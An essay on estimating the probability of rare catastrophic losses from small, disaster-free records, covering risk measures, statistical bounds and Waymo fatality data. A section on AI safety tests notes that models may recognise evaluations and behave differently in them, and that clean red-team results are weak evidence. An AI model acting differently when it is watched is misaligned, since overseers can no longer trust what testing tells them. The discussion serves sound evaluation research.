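# Estimating catastrophic tail probabilities from limited experience

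## What must a risk-sensitive agent know about rare losses?

Estimating catastrophic tail probabilities means judging how likely very large losses are, using experience that contains few or none of them. Insurers face this problem with earthquakes, and engineers with dam failures. It also arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by acting and receiving rewards.

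An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a robot, a trading program or a person. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual goal as maximizing the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode such as one car trip or one trading day. People who study risk mostly measure losses instead, so this section uses the loss, L, which is the return with its sign flipped. Bad outcomes are large positive numbers, and a gain of 1 is a loss of −1.

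Because the world is uncertain, the same policy can produce different losses on different occasions, so a full description of its losses is a probability distribution. The tail of that distribution contains the largest, rarest losses. A catastrophe is a very large, irreversible loss.

Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.999 and loses 500 with probability 0.001, while a safe alternative always pays 0.4. The gamble's average gain is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499, so a risk-neutral agent, which considers only the average, takes the gamble. Whether that is sensible depends on how averse the agent is to the rare loss, which can be formalized in several ways.

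### Objectives that give weight to the tail

The simplest tail measure is the quantile at level α, known in finance as value at risk. It is the smallest number x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least α, so the agent loses more than x with probability at most 1−α. For the gamble, the quantile at level 0.99 is −1, meaning a gain of 1, because the agent wins 99.9% of the time. It would still be −1 if the disaster cost five million. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, count this failure to account for the severity of the damage among the main faults of value at risk.

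Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging over everything beyond the quantile. In the form that Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use, with q(u) for the quantile at level u, it is

CVaR at level α = 1/(1−α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

In words, it is the average loss in the worst 1−α share of cases. For smooth distributions this equals the average loss given that the loss is at least the quantile, and many texts use that shortcut as the definition. The gamble shows why one should be careful with it. Its 0.99 quantile is −1, every possible loss is at least −1, and so the shortcut returns the plain average and approves the gamble. The definition that Acerbi and Tasche defend counts only as much of the probability sitting at the quantile as it takes to fill the worst 1%. Here that means 0.1% of cases at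 a loss of 500 and 0.9% at a gain of 1:

(0.001 × 500 − 0.009 × 1) / 0.01 = 49.1.

An agent that minimizes CVaR at level 0.99 therefore compares a loss of about 49 with a sure gain of 0.4 and refuses the gamble. It would make the same choice at most other levels, because for any α up to 0.999 the gamble's CVaR is 0.501/(1−α) − 1, which is worse than the safe option once α exceeds about 0.17.

Entropic risk does not cut the distribution at a threshold. It passes every loss through an exponential, takes the average, and converts back:

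entropic risk = (1/β) log E[exp(βL)].

The parameter β > 0 sets how risk-averse the agent is. The formula approaches the average loss as β shrinks towards 0, and the worst possible loss as β grows. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) states these limits in terms of rewards. For the gamble, β = 0.001 gives a gain of 0.35, which is already slightly worse than the safe option. The formula gives a loss of 13 at β = 0.01 and a loss of 431 at β = 0.1.

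Because of the exponential, entropic risk requires a much thinner tail than CVaR does. CVaR is finite whenever the average loss is, but entropic risk is finite only if large losses become rare faster than exp(βL) grows. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) has to assume exponentially bounded tails to estimate it. One of the paper's examples is an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution with an average of 2.4. From the paper's formula, the entropic risk is about 3.3 at β = 2 and infinite from β ≈ 4.2 upwards. No sample would reveal this, because the estimate from any finite set of observed losses is finite and can never exceed the largest loss in the set.

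The remaining objective is to maximize return subject to a cap δ on the probability of ruin, meaning a failure the agent can't recover from. Kushwaha and colleagues list preventing bankruptcy, spacecraft crashes and blackouts among its uses. The standard method assigns a value of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, so that the expected total is the probability of failure. If losing 500 would bankrupt the agent and δ is 1 in 10,000, the gamble's probability of ruin is ten times the cap. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, which can weaken this constraint. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a ruin at step 500 counts for less than 1% of its full weight, so the agent satisfies a much looser cap than the one its designer set.

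### The same agent after 500 trials

All these calculations used known odds. Suppose instead that the agent has to learn the odds by playing the gamble 500 times, and that it can absorb a loss of 500 and keep playing. It then estimates the odds from the empirical distribution, which gives each of the 500 observations a weight of 1/500 and any outcome it hasn't observed a probability of zero.

The chance that 500 plays contain no disaster is 0.999^500, or about 61%. In that case every observed outcome is a gain of 1, so the estimated average, CVaR and entropic risk all equal a gain of 1, and the estimated probability of ruin is zero. The risk-averse agent then takes the gamble, just like the risk-neutral one. Making it more risk-averse does not help, because every level α and every β give the same answer with these data. The problem is that the estimated distribution has no tail, not that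 the agent has the wrong objective.

(If one disaster does turn up, which happens about 30% of the time, the estimated CVaR is 99, roughly double the truth. The agent refuses, though partly by luck.)

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in risk-averse learning algorithms generally, which tend to ignore risk when data are scarce. Its example is a car that earns more reward the faster it drives and only rarely meets a slippery road.

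*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 versions of a simulated humanoid, saved at different points in training, to find the one least likely to fall over. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. A search aimed at difficult starting positions soon made the weak versions fall, and it identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen.

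People behave in a similar way. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered students a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. When the students read the odds, 64% took the sure loss. When they had to learn the odds by drawing as many samples as they liked, only 28% did. Across the experiment's six problems, the median student stopped after about 15 draws in total, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true frequency. Small samples alone would push choices toward the gamble, though the experimenters also considered that students might overweight recent draws. The groups were small, with 25 people for each problem.

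### When the loss cannot be undone

The 500 trials rested on the generous assumption that the agent survives a disaster and can add it to the record. If the loss of 500 is a catastrophe in the strict sense, an agent that suffers it stops playing. Among agents still playing after 500 trials, the share with a spotless record is therefore 100% rather than 61%, and every one of them estimates the risk at zero. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the general point in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that evidence of ruin comes too late to help avoid it.

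Most learning theory leaves out catastrophic losses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that trial-and-error methods work only if we assume catastrophe is impossible. Some models assume that actions have no lasting effect, others that every effect is reversible or that someone resets the agent after each episode. A real self-driving car gets no reset, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that it cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. The car also needs to know the probability of a crash but observes only whether one happened, though near misses may sometimes give a hint.

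More exploration does not solve this problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, under a mild assumption, that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in any environment eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become impossible to bring about. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. Training in a simulator makes all mistakes recoverable, but Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations once it is in the world. That seems likely, although how much it matters depends on how good the simulator is.

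Irreversibility also changes the arithmetic of repetition. If each play carries a probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin within T plays is

1 − (1−p)^T.

With p = 1/1000, the probability of ruin is about 10% after 100 plays, 50% after 693 and 99.3% after 5,000. The formula holds even if the plays are not independent, provided p is the probability of ruin on each play given survival so far.

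This is enough to reverse the risk-neutral choice from the start of the section. Suppose the loss of 500 also ends the game. An agent that always gambles then expects a total gain of 499 × (1 − 0.999^T) over T plays, which stays below 499, while the safe option yields 0.4 × T, which grows without limit. Beyond about 460 plays, the safe option has the higher expected total. Over a long horizon, even a risk-neutral agent should therefore reject always gambling if it knows the odds.

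*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) concludes that nobody can judge a risky exposure in isolation. Someone who rides a motorcycle, smokes, flies a private plane and joins the mafia may find each risk tolerable, but together these risks make an early death nearly certain. On this view, people who seem too worried about a single small gamble in an experiment may be showing a habit that suits a life full of such gambles.

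Taleb and colleagues hold that repeated exposure to a tiny risk of ruin leads to ruin with probability 1. This is correct if the risk per exposure stays above some fixed positive level. But if the risk falls fast enough as the agent learns that the successive probabilities have a finite sum, and none of them equals 1, the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever. Repeated exposure still requires the agent to estimate the risk more precisely. To keep the chance of ruin below 1% over 10,000 plays, the risk per play must stay below about one in a million, and the agent would have to distinguish that from one in a thousand without ever seeing the event.

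### How often, and how bad

The objectives use the catastrophe's frequency and severity differently. The table shows the original gamble, then the gamble with the catastrophe twice as frequent, then with the catastrophe twice as severe.

| Objective | Lose 500, 1 in 1,000 | Lose 500, 2 in 1,000 | Lose 1,000, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | gain of 0.499 | loss of 0.002 | loss of 0.001 |
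| Quantile at level 0.99 | gain of 1 | gain of 1 | gain of 1 |
| CVaR at level 0.99 | loss of 49.1 | loss of 99.2 | loss of 99.1 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | loss of 13 | loss of 25 | loss of 314 |
| Probability of the disaster | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

For CVaR, a factor-of-two error in the frequency of a rare loss matters about as much as the same error in its severity. For entropic risk, severity matters far more because it is in the exponent. A cap on the probability of ruin depends only on frequency, once someone has decided what counts as ruin. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so any positive probability of it outweighs every finite benefit, and the only remaining question is whether the probability is zero. They allow that some risks are zero for practical purposes, but no finite record can establish an exact zero, so the decision depends heavily on judging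 which risks are genuine.

Evidence about the severity of a rare loss also comes from different sources than evidence about its probability. A car maker can learn from physics, crash tests and other people's accidents what a collision at a given speed does to a passenger, even if its own software has never caused one. Data from elsewhere help much less in estimating how often the software will cause a collision, because that depends on the particular software and the roads it drives on. In other cases, severity is harder to estimate. A trading firm may know that markets jump every few years but have little idea how large the next jump will be.

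Five hundred plays without a disaster provide some evidence about how often disasters happen, but none about their size, because the record contains no example to measure. If a disaster struck one play in ten, the chance of 500 clean plays would be about 1 in 10^23, so the agent can safely rule out that rate. It cannot rule out a rate of one in a thousand, which would give a 61% chance of 500 clean plays.

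## What does a long run without a catastrophe show?

To find the highest disaster rate that 500 clean plays leave believable, the agent has to decide how improbable a record it is willing to believe in, and the usual choice is 5%. If every play carries the same probability p of disaster, independently of the others, then n plays are all clean with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

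p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would have been less than 5%. For n = 500, the bound is 0.6%, six times the gamble's true rate of 0.1%.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for long records the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for medical readers in 1983. By this rule, an agent needs about three million trials without a catastrophe to show that a risk is below one in a million.

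The 95% means that a gamble with a rate above 0.6% would have failed this test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.6%. If an agent tests a hundred gambles whose rates are all just above 0.6%, it should expect about five of them to pass.

A risk-neutral agent that knows the size of the loss should take the running gamble only if the disaster rate is below about 0.12%, because above that rate the sure gain of 0.4 is better on average. The bound falls to 0.12% after about 2,500 clean plays. The true rate is 0.1%, so the gamble is worth taking for such an agent, but the agent has only an 8% chance of playing that many times without a disaster. When the true rate is close to the acceptable rate, even a patient agent will usually see a disaster before its clean record is long enough to justify the gamble.

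### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution over the unknown rate, called the prior, and updates it using the record. A uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice for assessors who want to assume little, puts more weight near 0 and near 1. After n clean plays, the probability that the next m plays are also clean is (n+1)/(n+m+1) under the uniform prior and approximately the square root of n/(n+m) under Jeffreys' prior.

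The table shows what these priors imply after 500 plays without a disaster. The last row adds an agent that initially gave the disaster a 50% chance of being impossible and otherwise held the uniform prior.

| Prior | 95% upper bound on the rate | Disaster on the next play | At least one disaster in the next 10,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.60% | 1 in 502 | 95% |
| Jeffreys' | 0.38% | 1 in 1,002 | 78% |
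| Half impossible, half uniform | 0 | 1 in 250,000 | 0.2% |

At the true rate, a disaster in the next 10,000 plays is almost certain, but the three agents, who have all seen the same data, give it probabilities ranging from 95% to 0.2%. With a known loss of 500, the gamble's expected gain on the next play is 0.002 under the uniform prior and 0.5 under Jeffreys', so a risk-neutral agent refuses it in the first case and accepts it in the second. Some feared disasters are impossible, and someone who suspects that this is one of them can reasonably use a prior like the third, even though it looks reckless here.

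These differences would become negligible if many disasters were on record, but they remain when there are none. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that an assessor who must specify a complete prior usually adds assumptions that nobody can justify, and that the conclusion is very sensitive to those assumptions when there are few or no failures.

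An alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below the design target". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many fatality-free miles a driverless car would need to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In the paper's example, the company aims to make its car a hundred times safer than that, and the assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that it has succeeded.

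The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at the target, the worst rate that the stated belief allows a good car to have. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the target and p for the human rate. Bayes' theorem then gives, to a close approximation,

n = log[19 × (1−θ)/θ] / (p − ε),

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95% confidence. With θ = 0.9 the answer is 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1 it is 476 million. The classical bound needs 275 million, and the formula gives nearly the same figure at θ = 0.5.

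A strong prior belief thus takes the place of about 200 million miles of driving, and it needs its own support. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, or formal checks on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car without relying on machine learning. In their 2020 paper they add that an assessor could start from the share of similarly verified systems that turned out to be sound. That seems like the right kind of evidence, though I expect few such systems have long enough histories to count. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the target, no matter how much clean driving there is, because the assessor expressed no belief about rates below it.

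A conservative prior doesn't help if the record is too crude. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A false alarm causes needless braking, while a missed alarm can cause a crash. A coarse log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions without distinguishing false alarms from missed ones. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a detailed log involves some guesswork, because when the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to use simulation to work out whether it would otherwise have crashed.

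### Driverless miles since 2016

The classical figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They estimated that demonstrating the reliability of self-driving cars in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and for some claims hundreds of billions. They calculated that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, and concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

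Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It added 50 million miles in a single quarter, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). One company has driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, much faster than the 2016 fleets could have. But it drove most of those miles after opening to the public, so RAND's point about proving safety before opening still stands.

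If those miles had included no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate, but they did include some. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars, none of them judged the car's fault. In two, human drivers hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of an unoccupied Waymo. The third death appears to be the one in Dallas reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), which happened in August, after the mileage count ended.

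Counting these deaths makes a large difference to the estimate. The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison should include them. If each collision counts as one event, two events in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. With all three, Waymo would need roughly 711 million miles before a fourth to bring the bound down to the human rate, which would take a little over two more years at its recent pace. Leaving out collisions that the car did nothing to cause is defensible, but then the human benchmark should leave out the equivalent ones.

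The benchmark also averages over every kind of American road. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) notes that Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways and cannot match human drivers on some factors, such as the time of day, and that Waymo's service areas get almost no snow.

More common accidents give much firmer results. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, but the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. It would be surprising if cars with so few injuries killed people at the human rate, but this is an inference from common accidents to rare ones, and the fatality record alone cannot confirm it.

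### Clean safety tests of AI models

AI developers face the same problem when they send a model several hundred harmful requests and it refuses them all. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far such a result should shift a reader's beliefs. Kaur works at a security vendor, but the calculation is short enough to check by hand.

Take a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. Compare the hypothesis that the model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts with the hypothesis that the share is only half as large. The likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a clean result should change the odds on the higher rate, is

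[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^520.

If p is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.073, and a reader who started at even odds should be 93% confident in the lower rate. If p is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the same reader should be only 56% confident. Kaur expresses the two results as 3.8 and 0.375 bits of evidence. A tenfold shift in the odds takes 458 clean prompts at 1 in 100, 4,602 at 1 in 1,000 and about 46,000 at 1 in 10,000. The shift at 1 in 1,000 is so weak that a cautious agent has good reason not to rule out the dangerous hypothesis.

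If the dangerous hypothesis puts the rate at 1 in 100, it predicts about five harmful answers in 520, while the safer hypothesis predicts between two and three. A single harmful answer is therefore evidence for the safer hypothesis, though weaker evidence than none at all. If the dangerous rate is instead 1 in 1,000, a single harmful answer is evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result would be for the safer one.

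Besides running more prompts, evaluators can strengthen the evidence with a skilled attack campaign. Suppose that such a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the 1 in 1,000 rate. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failures together provide less evidence than that. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. The success rate against acceptable models is hard to estimate, since estimating it requires models that somebody already knows to be acceptable. Evaluators can also learn more from each prompt by forecasting from graded risk scores, which record how close each answer came to harm.

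Agents that carry out long tasks add a complication, because the risk depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a published test of a dangerous task with four milestones. The testers started the agent ten times from each milestone, and it failed all forty times. The aim of the new analysis is to find how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

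If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures cover 169 attempts by a simple formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, they cover only 10, because it then needs four successes in total rather than four in a row. With success probability p at each milestone, the chance of four successes in a row over B attempts is about B × p^4, while the chance of four in total is about (B × p)^4/24, which grows with the fourth power of B.

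Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at any point in deployment is no higher than the probabilities measured from the prepared starting positions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test does not check this assumption. It can fail when the steps of a task share a cause. If one hidden circumstance makes every step succeed together, the agent is as likely to complete a two-step task as a single step, but multiplying the probabilities would give a much lower estimate.

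The October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, illustrates the limits of such evidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim is right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In Kaur's terms, a test that would give much the same result whether the risk was high or low has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Reassurance based on limited capability stops applying as models improve, so today's clean record should count for little when judging their successors.

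### Kinds of event nobody has seen

All these calculations concern a disaster that somebody has already thought of. The Good–Turing estimate addresses the chance that the next event will be of a kind missing from the record altogether. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If a fleet operator has 2,000 incident reports and 40 kinds of incident appear only once, the next report has about a 2% chance of describing a new kind.

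The estimate works because the number of kinds seen exactly once indicates the total probability of kinds not yet seen. A kind with probability q goes unseen in n observations with probability (1−q)^n, so the expected total probability of unseen kinds is the sum of q(1−q)^n over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of nq(1−q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives the sum of q(1−q)^(n−1), which is the expected unseen probability after n−1 observations. The argument assumes only independent draws from a fixed distribution, so it needs no prior or guess at how many kinds exist.

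The estimator is nearly useless for the running gamble. After 500 clean plays, the agent has seen one kind of outcome 500 times and no kind exactly once, so the estimated probability of unseen outcomes is zero. If exactly one of the 500 plays was a disaster, the estimate is 1 in 500, even though no kind of outcome remains unseen. The errors cancel on average, as the derivation shows, but the estimate is wrong in about nine runs out of ten.

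Good–Turing estimation works better where rare events come in many varieties, as traffic incidents do, because the steady appearance of new kinds then suggests that more will follow. It doesn't indicate how severe the next new kind will be. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the events, since finer categories produce more kinds seen only once.

### Trials that do not repeat each other

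The formula (1−p)^n assumes that trials are independent. When they are dependent, a run without a catastrophe is usually less informative than its length suggests. Test prompts, for example, often come in families built from one template. Kaur applies a standard approximate correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within families. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

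A clean run is even weaker evidence of safety when a hidden condition lasts for many trials. Suppose the running gamble is dangerous only in certain 100-play periods, and that a dangerous period always produces a disaster. Then 500 clean plays amount to five observations, and up to 45% of periods could be dangerous. Similarly, a bank that has made money on 2,500 consecutive trading days may have operated through only one credit cycle.

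Conditions also have to stay the same, but Waymo's miles come from a long succession of software versions. In November 2025 it finished updating its fleet because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that regulators later opened an investigation because most of the known incidents came after the fix. If only the latest 50 million miles counted as evidence about the current system, even a record with no deaths would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier miles is too strict, since most of the system presumably carries over from one version to the next. Zhao and colleagues (2020) handle this by having assessors state how they believe the failure rates before and after a change are related.

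A test may also differ from deployment in ways that matter for rare failures. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no limit on the rate of harm in use unless the assessor assumes some link between the test prompts and the real ones, because the harm could all occur in situations that the test leaves out. AI models may also recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it, a problem that a longer test would not fix. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may do this, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

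### Records that only survivors keep

Whether a disaster-free record tells us anything about the risk of a fatal disaster depends on how the record reached the person reading it, even though only disaster-free records survive.

Suppose half of all agents face a ruin rate of 1 in 1,000 per play and half face 1 in 100. After 500 plays, 61% of the first group and 0.7% of the second survive. About 99% of survivors therefore face the lower rate, so a survivor is right to feel reassured. Now suppose a promoter starts 1,000 investment funds, all with the higher rate. About seven will survive 500 periods, and the promoter advertises one of them. The promoter would have had a fund with a clean record at either rate, so the advertisement is no evidence that the fund is safe.

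The 95% bound also needs care because its guarantee covers everyone who starts playing, including those who are ruined before they can calculate a bound. If the true rate of ruin is 1% per play, every agent who survives 500 plays calculates an upper bound of 0.6%, which is below the true rate.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom apply survival bias to humanity in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a deadly kind of event had probability P of striking in a past era, and our ancestors would have survived it with probability Q. Among histories that still contain observers, the share with the event is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that share is only 9%. They argue that people who estimate extinction-level risks from Earth's past will therefore underestimate them, and that the error is worst for the deadliest events.

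Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the historical record contains no such bias. The disagreement is about whether observers should treat their own survival as evidence or take it for granted. Suppose the risk is either 50% or 1%, with Q still at 10%. The chance of surviving with no event on record is 50% under the higher risk and 99% under the lower, so a clean record favours the lower risk by a factor of about two. Someone who takes survival for granted divides each figure by the chance of surviving, which gives 91% and 99.9%, so the clean record provides almost no evidence for the lower risk.

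For an agent that existed before the risk began, I think the critics are clearly right. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner whose entire firing squad misses. The misses are strong evidence that something prevented the shots from hitting, even though the prisoner had to survive to wonder about them. The case is harder for dangers that predate all human observers, because it depends on how to reason about the possibility of never having existed, which philosophers have not settled.

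Some records avoid the dispute altogether. The Moon keeps the scars of asteroid impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survives to count them.

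## How far can a tail average computed from data be trusted?

A clean record limits how often disasters can happen. CVaR also depends on how bad they are, and an agent can learn about severity only from the largest losses in its record. The usual estimate starts with the empirical quantile q̂, which is the quantile of the n observed losses at level α, and adds the average excess beyond it. Pérez Mendoza and Godin write it as

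estimated CVaR = q̂ + 1/(n(1−α)) × Σ max(Lᵢ − q̂, 0),

where Lᵢ is the i-th observed loss. When n(1−α) is a whole number, this is the average of the n(1−α) largest losses. With 500 observations and α = 0.99, the estimate averages five losses, and the other 495 matter only because they show where the tail begins. With α = 0.999, n(1−α) is one half, and the estimate is simply the largest loss on record.

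*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) uses a shorter formula that adds up every loss at or above q̂ and divides by n(1−α). The paper assumes a continuous distribution, where ties never occur. On 500 clean plays of the running gamble, every loss ties at −1, and the formula gives a gain of 100 from a gamble that never pays more than 1.

### What a guarantee costs

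Suppose losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the agent wants 95% confidence that its estimate falls short of the true CVaR by no more than 0.1σ. By the standard large-sample approximation, it needs about 5,700 observations at α = 0.99, of which only about 57 lie in the tail, and about 39,000 at α = 0.999, of which about 39 do.

A concentration bound is stronger than this approximation, because it holds at every sample size and for a whole class of distributions. Prashanth and colleagues prove one for light tails, meaning that the chance of a loss above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. For small errors ε, it is

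P(|estimate − CVaR| > ε) ≤ 6 exp(−c n ε² (1−α)² / (2(σ² + v²))).

Here v is the true quantile at level α, σ measures the spread of the losses, and c depends on how densely losses cluster around v. Since c is unknown, the bound shows how the required sample size grows but can't be used to calculate it.

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, supply explicit constants for sub-Gaussian losses, whose tails are at least as thin as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate falls short by at most

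σ/(1−α) × √(2 log(2/δ)/n) + |q̂ − mean| × (√(log(1/δ)/(2n(1−α))) + log(1/δ)/(3n(1−α))).

The first term dominates, so making 1−α ten times smaller requires nearly a hundred times as much data. The paper also proves a tighter bound for losses within a known range, which applies to the running gamble if the agent knows that the worst loss is 500. The table gives the number of observations needed for 95% confidence.

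| Assumption and permitted shortfall | α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal losses, 0.1σ, approximation | 5,700 | 39,000 |
| Any sub-Gaussian losses, 0.1σ, guarantee | 11 million | 960 million |
| Running gamble, worst loss known, 25, guarantee | 47,000 | 7.6 million |

The first two rows differ partly because the bound in the second must cover every sub-Gaussian distribution and partly because its proof is looser than necessary. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that (1−α)² in the underlying inequality can be replaced by 1−α, which would cut the second row by a factor of very roughly 1/(1−α). In the third row, the requirement grows more than tenfold because the true CVaR also rises, from 49 to 500.

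For heavy tails, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that the average of |L|^p lies below a known number u, for some p above 1 and at most 2. Their bound becomes

P(|estimate − CVaR| > ε) ≤ 8 exp(−c n [(1−α)ε]^(p/(p−1))).

The exponent p/(p−1) is 2 when p = 2, 3 when p = 1.5 and 11 when p = 1.1, so moving from α = 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the required data by 100, 1,000 and 100 billion respectively.

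This bound applies to a modified estimator that ignores the i-th observation if it exceeds (ui/log(1/δ))^(1/p). The cutoff rises as data accumulate and stops one extreme loss from dominating a small sample, but it can also discard the loss that matters most. The running gamble has an average squared loss of about 251. With p = 2, u = 251 and δ = 0.05, the estimator would ignore a loss of 500 at any point in roughly the first 3,000 plays. (The gamble's two outcomes violate the theorem's continuity assumption, but the cutoff works the same way.) The agent also can't estimate u from a record without a 500 loss, because the average squared loss in that record is 1.

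### Why no method can do without an assumption

All these guarantees require some restriction on losses that the agent may never have seen. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that some such restriction is necessary even to estimate a plain average.

Suppose the running gamble also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a much larger loss. An agent that plays 500 times has a 99.95% chance of never seeing that loss. A loss of a million would lower the average gain by about 1, while a loss of a billion would lower it by about 1,000. The agent will almost always see the same kind of record in both cases, so it cannot tell from the record which average is right.

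*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) extends this example to a general proof about confidence intervals. The proof starts with any distribution of losses and any number y above its mean, then mixes in a huge loss with a tiny probability η, chosen so that the mean becomes exactly y. A valid 95% interval must contain y with probability at least 95% under the new distribution. But n draws from the new distribution include the huge loss with probability at most nη, so under the original distribution the interval must contain y with probability at least 95% − nη. Making the added loss larger lets η shrink towards zero. Under the original distribution, the interval must therefore contain each y above the mean with probability at least 95%, so its expected length is infinite.

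CVaR is never smaller than the mean, so any valid upper bound on CVaR is also an upper bound on the mean. Without restrictions on the tail, no useful upper bound on the mean is possible, so none is possible for CVaR either.

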